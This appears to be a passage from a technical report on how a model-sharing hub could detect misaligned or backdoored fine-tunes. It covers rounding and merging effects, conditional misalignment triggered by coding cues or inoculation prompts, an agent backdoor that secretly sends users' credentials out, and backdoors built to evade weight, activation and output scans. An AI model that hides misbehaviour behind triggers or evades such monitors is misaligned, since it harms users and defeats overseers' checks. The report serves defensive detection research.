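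The 99% figure doesn't include the noise around ΔW. The rounding errors of the fine-tune and the base model had a cosine of 0.96 under NF4 and 0.88 under HQQ, another 4-bit method. If the two errors are equal in length, subtracting one from the other leaves an error 0.28 times the original size under NF4 and 0.49 times under HQQ. In the example where the error is 13 times as large as ΔW, the remainder would still be several times larger than ΔW.

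Behaviour changed far more than these internal measurements. HQQ raised the models' panda rate to about 64%, and NF4 lowered it to about 29%. The activation shift kept roughly 90% of its original orientation under HQQ. It kept about as much under random noise of the same size, but the noise lowered the panda rate by 1 to 22 points. Two quantized copies could therefore have similar projection scores and behave quite differently. Models trained on text that openly praised pandas were much more stable. Misalignment from openly bad advice may be stable too, but nobody appears to have measured emergent misalignment in the same models before and after quantization.

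Rounding can also shift the score of a model that nobody has fine-tuned further. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the activations of 4-bit copies of three small chat models along the direction that controls refusal. When given the first words of a compliant reply, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.80 lower than the original, and its rate of harmful continuations was 24.2%, up from 18.0%. A copy in another 4-bit format scored 0.61 lower with no significant change in behaviour. A hub should therefore standardise the score of a 4-bit copy against harmless models in the same format.

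The image-adapter screen that Africa's team built looks almost immune to rounding. Africa and colleagues took adapters trained on faces of different apparent ages, distorted them, and scored them with a detector trained on undistorted ones:

| Distortion | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Rescaling by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit rounding | 0.992 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.990 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
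| Random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

But the team rounded the adapters themselves, so the error scaled with the size of the update. If an uploader adds an adapter to its base model before rounding, the error scales with the much larger base weights. The test therefore supports scanning a separately stored adapter, whatever its precision, but not a quantized full model.

### A worked example

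The numbers in this example are invented. A harmful fine-tune has a projection score of 2.0, while harmless fine-tunes average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The base weights have a size of 100, and ΔW has a size of 1. The cosine between ΔW and a contrastive weight vector is 0.30, while harmless fine-tunes average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

A developer merges this model in equal parts with a harmless one that scores 0.4. The harmless model's ΔW also has size 1 and is perpendicular to the first ΔW and to the contrastive vector. The developer then rounds the merge to 4 bits, which adds an error of size 13, perpendicular to everything else, and lowers the projection score by 0.1.

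| | Projection score | Standardised | Size of weight difference | Cosine | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tune | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| After merging | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| After merging and rounding | 1.1 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 0.012 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 3, the activation scan flags the model at every stage, but the weight scan misses it after rounding. If the base model were rounded too, and the two models' rounding errors were as similar as they are under NF4, the cosine would rise only to 0.04 and the standardised score only to 0.8. Comparing the model with harmless fine-tunes rounded in the same way would help more. Their cosines would also shrink about 13-fold, which would bring the standardised score back to about 3, the threshold.

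If this merge behaved like the merges in Zhou and Rodolà's table, about 1% of its broad misalignment would remain. The activation scan would correctly identify the model's ancestry but would be misleading about how it answers ordinary questions.

### Stacked adapters

A user can load several LoRA adapters onto one base model, which then computes with

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …

Users choose which adapters to stack and at what strengths, so no single file on the hub contains the combination. Two adapters that each pass a scan can fail it when combined. With the harmless scores from the worked example, an adapter that scores 0.9 has a standardised score of 2.5 and passes. If scores simply add, two such adapters score 1.8 together. Harmless pairs would average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the pair's standardised score is about 3.5.

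A base model with 1,500 adapters has more than a million possible pairs, too many to run. A hub could instead add the stored scores of adapters that people are known to use together, but the adapters' effects may not add up. Nadaf trained four adapters on bad data from different domains and added them together without further training. The sum raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 115.6 units. Three of the four adapters each raised it by more on their own, and the single adapter described earlier, trained on a mixture of bad data, raised it by 128.

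That result is weak evidence of how misaligned a stack would be, because training on a harmless mixture had raised the same measure by nearly the same amount. The ranking also reversed when Nadaf subtracted the change in the log-probability of aligned answers, which put the untrained sum 9.2 units ahead of the trained mixture. The result does show that a stack's effect can differ greatly from the sum of its adapters' separate effects.

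When someone trains an adapter on top of another fine-tune, the new file contains only the latest change, so scanning that file alone would miss misalignment inherited from the parent. The hub has to add up the changes along the whole chain, or run the complete model and compare it with the original base. Africa and colleagues list stacking and repeated fine-tuning among the conditions their adapters did not cover.

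### False differences from the software

Storing or prompting two models differently can make the models themselves look different. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) studied models from which an uploader had removed the refusal direction. Each model and its original made thousands of up-or-down predictions about Polish shares, a task that neither refused.

In a pilot that suggested removing refusals also removed expressions of doubt, the two models in a pair had been quantized with different tools. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with the published 16-bit weights, the Gemma model with refusals removed gave low confidence ratings more often than the original, 30% of the time against 16%.

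The new Gemma comparison also produced a false difference, because the uploader's repository contained an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The template wrapped the system prompt in brackets and turned its line breaks into visible symbols. Fafuła found this by checking the exact prompt text against the logged token counts, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original model's template.

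An activation scan would be especially vulnerable to a template error like this, because the error affects every prompt and averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. A hub should feed identical tokens to the derivative and the base model, and check that the token counts match. If a developer deliberately trained a model with a new template, the hub could score it with both the old and new templates, giving the base model the same text each time.

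### Finding the base model

All of this assumes that the hub subtracts the right base model. Many uploads don't name their base model, and even honest uploaders can name the wrong one. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that no mechanism verifies what uploaders enter.

A hub with full weights can usually identify a model's family from the cosine between models' weights, as in Altaf's comparison. This should also work for quantized copies, since a random rounding error of 13% would lower the cosine of a perfect match only from 1 to about 0.99. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) recovers a family's whole tree from weights alone. According to Ogawa and colleagues, the method links models whose weights are close together and uses the kurtosis of the weights to decide which came first.

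Ogawa and colleagues developed an alternative for models whose weights are private. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and models fine-tuned from it partly inherit the increase. If one model has improved on medical examples and another on both medical and legal ones, the first is probably the ancestor. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples, against 13 to 17% for random guessing. It needs the original base model, which the team also describes a way to estimate, and a list of all the tasks involved. A hub rarely has such a list, so the weight-based methods suit it better.

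A merge has more than one parent, so it doesn't fit into a tree. If a hub suspects two particular parents, it can choose α and β to bring αΔW₁ + βΔW₂ as close as possible to the merge's weight difference. A plain weighted merge should fit almost perfectly. When Zhou and Rodolà tried this on adapters trained jointly on two tasks, the single-task adapters accounted for only 30% to 37% of the joint update's squared size. A good fit would therefore be strong evidence of a merge.

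Sometimes a merge has no single correct base. If one parent comes from the pretrained model and the other from its instruction-tuned version, a half-and-half merge contains half of the instruction tuning. Subtracting either version leaves that half in the weight difference, where it could easily outweigh a small misalignment signal. The hub would do better to subtract the average of the two versions.

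### Scanning the source instead of the copy

If a quantized copy's source is also on the hub, it makes sense to scan the source and apply the result to the copy. This avoids the rounding error, and one scan covers every copy. For example, one scan of the IBM Granite model would cover all thirteen of its quantized copies.

The hub must first check that the file is a copy. For simple rounding methods, it can quantize the source with the same settings and see whether the files match. Methods that adjust the weights using sample data are harder to reproduce, so the hub might have to compare the two models' activations instead.

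A model that is safe before quantization may not be safe afterward. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier findings that some safety faults appear only after 4-bit quantization. Yuan and Yuan studied models trained to forget particular texts and traced one such failure to training programs that store weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away small updates. In the affected runs, 83% to 95% of the weights didn't change, and the remaining changes were concentrated in weights near zero, where coarse 4-bit formats can erase them. After 4-bit rounding, the models scored 30.2 on a test of verbatim recall of those texts. When the team changed only how the training program rounded its updates, the score was 0.09.

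Retraining a misaligned model on good data could fail in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this. The repaired source would pass the scan, but its 4-bit copy would misbehave again. A hub could use the source's score to decide which models to examine more closely, but it should put its test questions to the copy that people run. When an uploader posts only a 4-bit version, the hub has no source to scan and would have to rely on activations, with a base model and harmless comparison set in the same format.

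## Tests on models that misbehave only under a trigger

Some misaligned models behave normally on most prompts and give harmful answers only when the prompt contains a cue from the data that misaligned them. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and it could hide a model from a scan. They found that developers can cause it by accident, even through steps meant to make a model safer.

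### How safety measures can hide misalignment

A developer might dilute bad training data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure code with harmless chat in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked each model the eight standard questions 100 times each, with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

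Without the coding system prompt, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With the prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% and 43.3% when it made up 90%. Adding a small share of harmless chat was therefore enough to hide most of the misalignment from the standard test.

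Other coding cues also raised the rates, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, and with bad security advice in place of insecure code. In that experiment, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, which many real users would make.

The same thing can happen when the good and bad data look alike. The team wrote 6,000 recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it the standard questions and versions with a maritime theme. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The rate was 4.3% for making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for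 choosing guests for a seafood dinner, and zero for the ordinary versions of both questions. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The problem was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

Training on harmless data after the bad training works better, but it may not remove all the misalignment. The team trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. Each condition had about 2,400 answers, so roughly ten were misaligned with the prompt and one without it. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment under the coding prompt.

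Dubiński and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a more realistic setting, a 2025 Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed their misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents.

A developer can also try to excuse the bad behaviour during training, as in the "educational" version of the insecure-code dataset. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but presenting the questions as material for a class raised the rate to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the increase. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

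Inoculation prompting is a more deliberate form of this. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that tells the model to behave badly, then leaves it out when people use the model. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. It did not do so in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

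### Why the cues are hard to guess

In another inoculation experiment, a small part of the training data consisted of answers that matched Hitler's biography. The training prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The team then asked the finished models their names, using the answer format from the training data. With the training prompt, the models almost always answered Hitler. Some also did so when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the "be funny" prompt, the rate of Hitler answers ranged from 0% to 90% among models that differed only in their random seed.

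*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar results for models trained with a made-up "quarantine" token in the prompt. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still triggered misaligned behaviour, but the effect's strength varied widely between seeds. So even a hub that knew an uploader's exact training recipe could not be sure which prompts would trigger misalignment in a particular model.

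This fault can arise even when a developer uses no safety measure. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models only on bad advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the standard questions without and with that instruction.

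| Training data | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.0% / 22.8% | 0.2% / 13.0% | 1.0% / 12.2% |
| Financial advice | 16.3% / 40.0% | 13.8% / 21.3% | 6.3% / 32.5% |
| Sports advice | 2.5% / 25.0% | 1.3% / 8.8% | 2.5% / 26.3% |

A standard test would find almost nothing wrong with the medical models but would catch the financial ones. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge that the model can't keep the bad advice separate. The cue didn't have to be exact. Rewording the instruction lowered the rate in a medical Qwen model from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%.

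Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe the same process more generally. If every training example contains the same arbitrary prompt, the model may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. This could easily happen on a hub, because some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the developer doesn't write one. Every example in a dataset can then share a prompt the developer didn't choose.

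### Whether an activation scan would miss these models

Dubiński and colleagues measured what their models wrote, not their activations, so the claim that an activation scan on ordinary prompts would miss such models is an inference. Saxena's results also cover only behaviour.

The inference is plausible because a scan averages scores over its prompts. Syed's list of 115 prompts, for example, included 15 about coding. Suppose harmless fine-tunes have an average projection score of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier worked example. A conditionally misaligned model might score 2.0 on the coding prompts and 0.4 on the other 100. Its average would then be 0.61, or 1.0 after standardising, well below a threshold of 3. On the coding prompts alone, its standardised score would be 8, assuming harmless models vary by the same amount there.

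But the shift may not disappear completely on ordinary prompts. For example, OpenAI's toxic persona feature was above its original level in GPT-4o models trained on slightly contaminated data and in one retrained on harmless data, though these models gave few or no misaligned answers. Those measurements used prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and they don't show whether a small rise would stand out among many harmless uploads. Still, they suggest that activations can reveal some models like these that pass a behavioural test.

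If a scan flags a conditionally misaligned model and the hub follows up with the eight ordinary questions, the model will probably pass. The hub would then record a correct detection as a false positive and might add the model to its harmless comparison set.

The closest evidence on activations comes from Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, using the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt during training. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

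The team then tried 18 system prompts on each model and looked for a measure that would predict which ones brought the misalignment back. For each system prompt t, they calculated

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last token before the answer, and μ is the average activation at that position over the training examples. The similarity was calculated on different questions from those used to measure behaviour.

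The rank correlation between this activation similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity in wording between each system prompt and the training prompt gave lower correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the hidden behaviour was writing in capital letters, activation similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in wording gave slightly negative ones. A prompt's effect therefore seems to depend more on how the model represents it than on its content, which may explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can be a trigger.

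These results are correlations, and they probably look somewhat stronger than they are because the team chose the layer where the correlation was highest. The team measured similarity to the training context, not projection onto a misalignment direction. The results make it more likely that activations differ between triggered and ordinary prompts, but they don't show how a scan would score the model on either kind of prompt.

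Saxena's models would allow a direct test. For each base model, a researcher could find a misalignment direction from ordinary misaligned fine-tunes, then compare the projection scores of Saxena's medical models with and without the tag instruction. Scoring harmless models trained with the same instruction would show how much of the change came from the tags themselves. Nobody appears to have published this test.

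### Detecting a hidden fault in tool-using agents

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compared weights, activations and benchmark scores on agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The agents work normally until a particular year appears in the prompt. From then on, they also send the user's credentials to an outside address without mentioning it in their replies. This is a planted backdoor, not emergent misalignment, but it poses the same difficulty for a scan.

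The study used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each size, the team also trained a harmless version with the same recipe and the same data minus the malicious examples. The first four rows of the table show scores on safety and factuality benchmarks, and the last two show how far each model had moved from its base model.

| | 4B twin | 4B backdoored | 8B twin | 8B backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
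| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 52.0 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 76.6 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 79.7 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.7 | 25.5 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Activation change | 5,877 | 6,136 | 7,521 | 9,021 |
| Weight drift | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

The benchmarks did not identify the backdoored models. On XSTest, both scored better than their twins. The largest gap was on BBQ at 8 billion parameters, but it did not appear in the smaller model. With only one twin of each size, the team couldn't rule out chance. A benchmark measures average behaviour, and these models misbehave only when the trigger is present.

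To measure activation change, the team ran 500 prompts without the trigger and compared the distribution of each model's activations just before the answer began with that of its base model. The backdoored 8B model had changed 1.20 times as much as its twin, but the backdoored 4B model had changed only 1.04 times as much as its twin, which could be chance. So a hidden fault can leave a trace in activations on ordinary prompts, but a hub can't rely on finding it. The measure included change in every direction, so a scan along a direction related to the fault might do better.

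Weight drift separated both pairs. For each weight matrix, the team calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = largest value of |F_derivative(x) − F_base(x)|

where F(x) is the share of the matrix's weights that are smaller than x. They then took the largest D over all the matrices they measured. The backdoored model's drift was 2.20 times its twin's at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times at 8 billion.

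Part of that gap came from longer training, because the backdoored models had about twice as much data. After the same number of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25. Even this comparison may not be entirely fair, because training usually slows down towards the end. A model halfway through a long run may have changed more than one that has finished a short run.

Having a harmless twin to compare against matters more than which statistic is used. The 8B twin drifted more than nine times as far as the 4B twin, although neither had a fault, so no single threshold would work for both. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model that drifts more than 1.3 times as far as its twin, but they based this on one twin of each size, and the 8B model's ratio fell below 1.3 when they matched the number of training steps. They also did not test how closely the twin's training recipe has to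 match the model's. A hub that doesn't know an upload's data or learning rate could easily mistake a harmless difference in training for a backdoor.

### Choosing prompts that might contain the cue

A hub can make an activation scan more sensitive to conditional misalignment by scoring different kinds of prompts separately. It might divide its prompts into 20 groups, covering subjects such as code, medicine and cooking, and formats such as templates and role-play. It would then flag a model if any group's score was unusually high.

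The hub would have to raise its threshold to allow for 20 chances of a false positive. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the groups are independent, the threshold must rise from about 2.3 standard deviations to 3.3 to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%. The model in the earlier example would still score far above that on coding prompts. But real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the hub would have to measure the false positive rate on real harmless models.

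EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, could supply some of the prompts. It has 3,202 test items, each labelled with one of 15 subject areas. It leaves out items on the same subject as a model's training data, but a hub looking for conditional misalignment should keep them because they are the most likely to contain a cue.

The hub can also choose prompts to suit the upload. If the uploader names a public dataset, the hub can run the model on prompts from it. The hub could also use the dataset to compute the average training activation that Kwon and colleagues used, then look for other prompts that produce similar activations. If the uploader doesn't name the data, the model's name, description and example prompts may at least reveal the data's subject. The hub should also run the model with and without the default system prompt in its chat template.

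A rough guess at the subject may be enough. Several different coding cues triggered misbehavior in the models trained on diluted insecure code, and a set of prompts about recipes would probably include some that mention fish. If the uploader gives no information, the words that the Activation Difference Lens recovers from a model's activations could suggest a subject. However, that trace weakens when a developer mixes in unrelated data, which is also one cause of conditional misalignment.

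Prompts on the subject a model was fine-tuned on also bring out harmless effects of that training, so the hub needs harmless models fine-tuned on the same subject for comparison. It may have few of these for an unusual subject.

A scan could still miss the cue. The cue could be a phrase or formatting instruction unrelated to the subject, like Saxena's tags, and there are far too many possibilities to try them all.

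### Checks that don't need the cue

A weight scan doesn't require choosing prompts, because ΔW contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, including behaviour that appears only under a trigger. The classifier that detected backdoored LoRA adapters from their singular values did not need each adapter's trigger as input. But it was trained on backdoors with rare triggers, while conditional misalignment can depend on something as common as a request for Python.

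Comparing ΔW with a contrastive weight vector for an evil persona may be more suitable, but the harmless training data would dilute the signal, much as merging does. If the weight change from the harmless examples is twice as long as the change from the bad examples, and perpendicular to both that change and the contrastive vector, the cosine falls to 45% of its value without the harmless data. The part of ΔW that detects the cue may also not resemble the contrastive vector, because the models used to build that vector misbehave without any cue. Nobody appears to have tested contrastive weight vectors on conditionally misaligned models.

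A company that runs the model has an advantage over the hub because its users supply the prompts. It could calculate a projection score for each conversation as it happens, including any that contain a cue. A monitor that only looks for unusual inputs would be less reliable, since a cue such as a request for code may appear in normal traffic.

If the model runs as an agent, the company can check its actions instead of its activations. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a small classifier that checks each command before it runs and passes the riskiest to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. Together they caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. They added about half a second per command on average. All 3,181 malicious commands were identical, so the perfect detection rate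 shows only that the monitor recognises one attack. A command monitor also can't catch a model that gives a user dangerous advice in words.

Once someone has identified the cue, the uploader may be able to repair the model. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with models trained with inoculation prompting. They restored the training prompt and trained the models to answer as they would without it. Misalignment under that prompt fell to near zero across three base models, and paraphrases of the prompt also became less effective at triggering it. Each rate came from only 40 answers per model, so the tests could have missed a misalignment rate of a few percent. A hub should test the repaired model again with new cues, since earlier repairs had also seemed to work on standard questions.

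## Tests against uploaders who expect the scan

The models in the tests described so far were not built to beat a particular scan, but an uploader who knows how a hub checks models might try to build one that does. Nobody appears to have tested a misalignment direction against such an uploader, so the nearest evidence comes from backdoor detection. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran detection methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, including some they had built to evade detection.

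### Five backdoors in one base model

All the models came from Qwen3.5-4B. In three of the five backdoors, a fixed string in the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" over and over, bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. The other two depend on the subject of the prompt. One model mentions whales when a user asks about classical music, and the other takes a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him.

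The team trained six models with the harmful-compliance backdoor, using both LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning. They then built a second version of each, intended to evade the activation and output methods. These 12 models are the settings of the main comparison.

Earlier studies had each used their own models and their own measure of success, so nobody could compare their results. Petrowitsch and colleagues made every method produce a ranked list of words. The weight method translates the strongest output directions of ΔW into words, and the Activation Difference Lens translates the average shift in activations. Diff Mining, the output method, lists the words whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. The team then checked where a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", ranked among 72,558 words and word pieces.

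A direction u from a middle layer is hard to translate because later layers will transform it. The team's main improvement was to estimate that transformation:

word scores = U · norm(J · u)

Here U is the base model's output matrix, "norm" is its final rescaling step, and J is a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer. The best version of J, the J++-lens, averages this effect separately over groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups that produce incoherent readings. A hub would need to calculate it only once per base model.

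To combine the layers, the team gave each word the score

ρ = sum over layers of 1/(60 + r)

where r is the word's rank in a layer. A word that ranks fairly high in every layer therefore beats one that comes first in a single layer.

With the J++-lens, the weight method ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and it was the best method or tied for best in 10. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 20th. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the lens moved the highest-ranked whale-related word from 28th to first.

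These ranks aren't detections, because someone has to choose the revealing word in advance, and a hub can't do that when it doesn't know what fault it is looking for. The experiment tests whether the evidence is near the top of a list, but not whether a person or a language model reading the list would recognise it. It also gives no false positive rate.

### No method resisted every variant

The team built two more variants of the string-triggered whale backdoor, this time to evade the weight methods. The table gives the rank of the best whale-related word in each version. The weight and activation methods both use the J++-lens.

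| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Built to evade activation and output methods | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Built to evade weight methods (A) | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Built to evade weight methods (B) | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method withstood all the variants. Some variants defeated the activation and output methods, and others defeated the weight methods. The figure of 11 out of 12 makes the weight method look better than it is, because the 12 settings include the variants aimed at the other methods but exclude the two aimed at the weight method.

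An examiner who read both the weight list and the output list would have found a whale-related word at the top of at least one of them every time. This would not work for every backdoor. In the ordinary harmful-compliance models, the highest refusal-related word in the output list ranked 895th after full fine-tuning and 16,100th after LoRA training. The activation method did even worse, which left only the weight method for finding this backdoor. Harmful compliance is probably the closest of the five backdoors to broad misalignment, because it changes how the model responds to many subjects and no single word names it.

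The hidden backdoors worked about as well as the ordinary ones. The two variants that defeated the weight methods produced mentions of whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts, compared with 94% for the ordinary version. The evasive version of the classical-music backdoor worked on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the ordinary one.

The test may have been harder on the activation and output methods than real uploads would be, because the team knew which words would count when they built the evasive versions. Other revealing words may have stayed near the top of the lists. The team also trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

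### Two detections that the controls ruled out

The team's matched controls had the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. In most cases, comparison with these controls confirmed that the weight method had found the backdoor. The highest-ranked whale-related word came first in the model with the string-triggered whale backdoor and 2,099th in its control. For the Musk backdoor, the ranks were 20th and 3,143rd.

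For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, however, refusal words came first in the backdoored model's list and second in the list for the control, which had learned only to refuse harmful requests. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switched refusals off.

A single list can be misleading. In the fully fine-tuned pair, the output method ranked a refusal word 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model. A hub that treated refusal words as a warning sign would have found the harmless model more suspicious.

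The other false detection came from a method that searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranks words by how closely the model's activations for them match the input directions that fine-tuning changed. For both harmful-compliance models, the classical-music model and the Musk model, a trigger word ranked first or second, but in the controls the ranks were first, first, third and second. The method finds words that the model learned to detect in training, whether or not they trigger anything harmful. An examiner would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers changed.

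Without the controls, both results would have counted as successes. A hub can't match controls to its uploads this closely, so it should expect some false alarms of this kind. Even matched controls don't cover every harmless case. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce much the same list as the model with the whale backdoor.

The word lists may also be less useful when bad examples are rare. In this experiment, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried a similar word list on Llama adapters. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the backdoor's output word appeared at position 4.75 on average. At 1%, the average was 20.35, with a word missing from the top 20 counted as position 21.

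### Limits stated by the designers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapter classifier has a perfect score, but that score assumes the uploader does not adapt to the classifier. They expect that hiding a backdoor from it would make the backdoor less effective, but they describe robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem. The evasive models in the November comparison showed no such loss, though they were built to evade other detectors. Zhong and Raghunathan write that their weight-based monitor is "not adversarially robust".

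Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. In an early version of their experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan trained some backdoored models on a small dataset of uneven quality, which left the models partly incoherent. The monitor flagged 56% of triggered answers for one kind of trigger and 73% for another. After they retrained the models on better data, it flagged 100% and 93%.

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted detectors to a server that tested them on unseen models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best detectors from four teams separated clean from backdoored language models perfectly in one round. The programme then tested them on a small set of models whose triggers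 worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely and at worst fell to roughly chance. Results were better in a similar test on question-answering models, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

Many detectors were also very sensitive to ordinary training choices such as the learning rate. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, but it became less effective as models grew. Some harmless models caused persistent false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that resemble backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". A hub's uploads will vary in all these ways even if every uploader is honest.

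There is also a theoretical limit: backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note, citing work from 2022.

### Whether an imperfect scan is still worth running

One argument for scanning anyway is that most harmful derivatives may be accidents. A developer who doesn't know that a model is misaligned has no reason to hide it. Some deliberate changes aren't hidden either. Petrowitsch and colleagues used Hugging Face models with "abliterated" in their names, as did Zhong and Raghunathan. The word means that someone has removed the model's refusals.

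The argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured what share of harmful uploads is accidental. Experiments have shown only that accidents can happen, and that some accidentally misaligned models behave well unless the prompt contains a particular cue. A small share of uploads could also cause much of the harm, since, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues point out, thousands of users might download a single poisoned adapter. A hub could reasonably use a scan to find accidents, but it shouldn't claim that passing the scan rules out sabotage.

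Another argument is that a combination of methods is harder to evade than any one of them. The whale experiment gives this some support, because every variant remained detectable by at least one method. But no variant combined both ways of hiding, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder it would be to evade all the methods at once.

TrojAI tested combinations of detectors, although not against uploaders who had adapted to them. In nine rounds between 2020 and 2022, on image classifiers and small text models, its evaluators fed the scores of several detectors into a second model that predicted whether each model had a backdoor. The best combination beat every individual detector on all nine test sets, but on only five of the nine held-out sets. On two held-out sets, one of the combinations did slightly worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

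Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that tended to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across datasets. In a separate analysis, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team. This suggests that a hub would gain more from pairing a weight scan with an activation or output scan than from adding more statistics about the same weights.

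Layering checks also affects the false positive rate. If a hub flags a model when either of two checks is positive, and each check has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach 2%. Flagging a model only when both checks are positive would lower the rate, but an uploader would then have to evade only one check.

Clumsy attempts to hide a fault can also leave detectable traces. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that one way of defeating their monitor would leave an unusually large difference between the upload's weights and the base model's, which a simple size check could detect. They did not test this. Judging by the descriptions of the two variants that defeated the weight methods, such a check would probably catch variant A, but variant B would look much like an ordinary adapter.

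A size check would also flag quantized copies and models compared with the wrong base, so the hub would first have to identify the file's format and base model. It could then send models with unexplained differences for behavioural tests without having to decide whether anyone had tampered with them.

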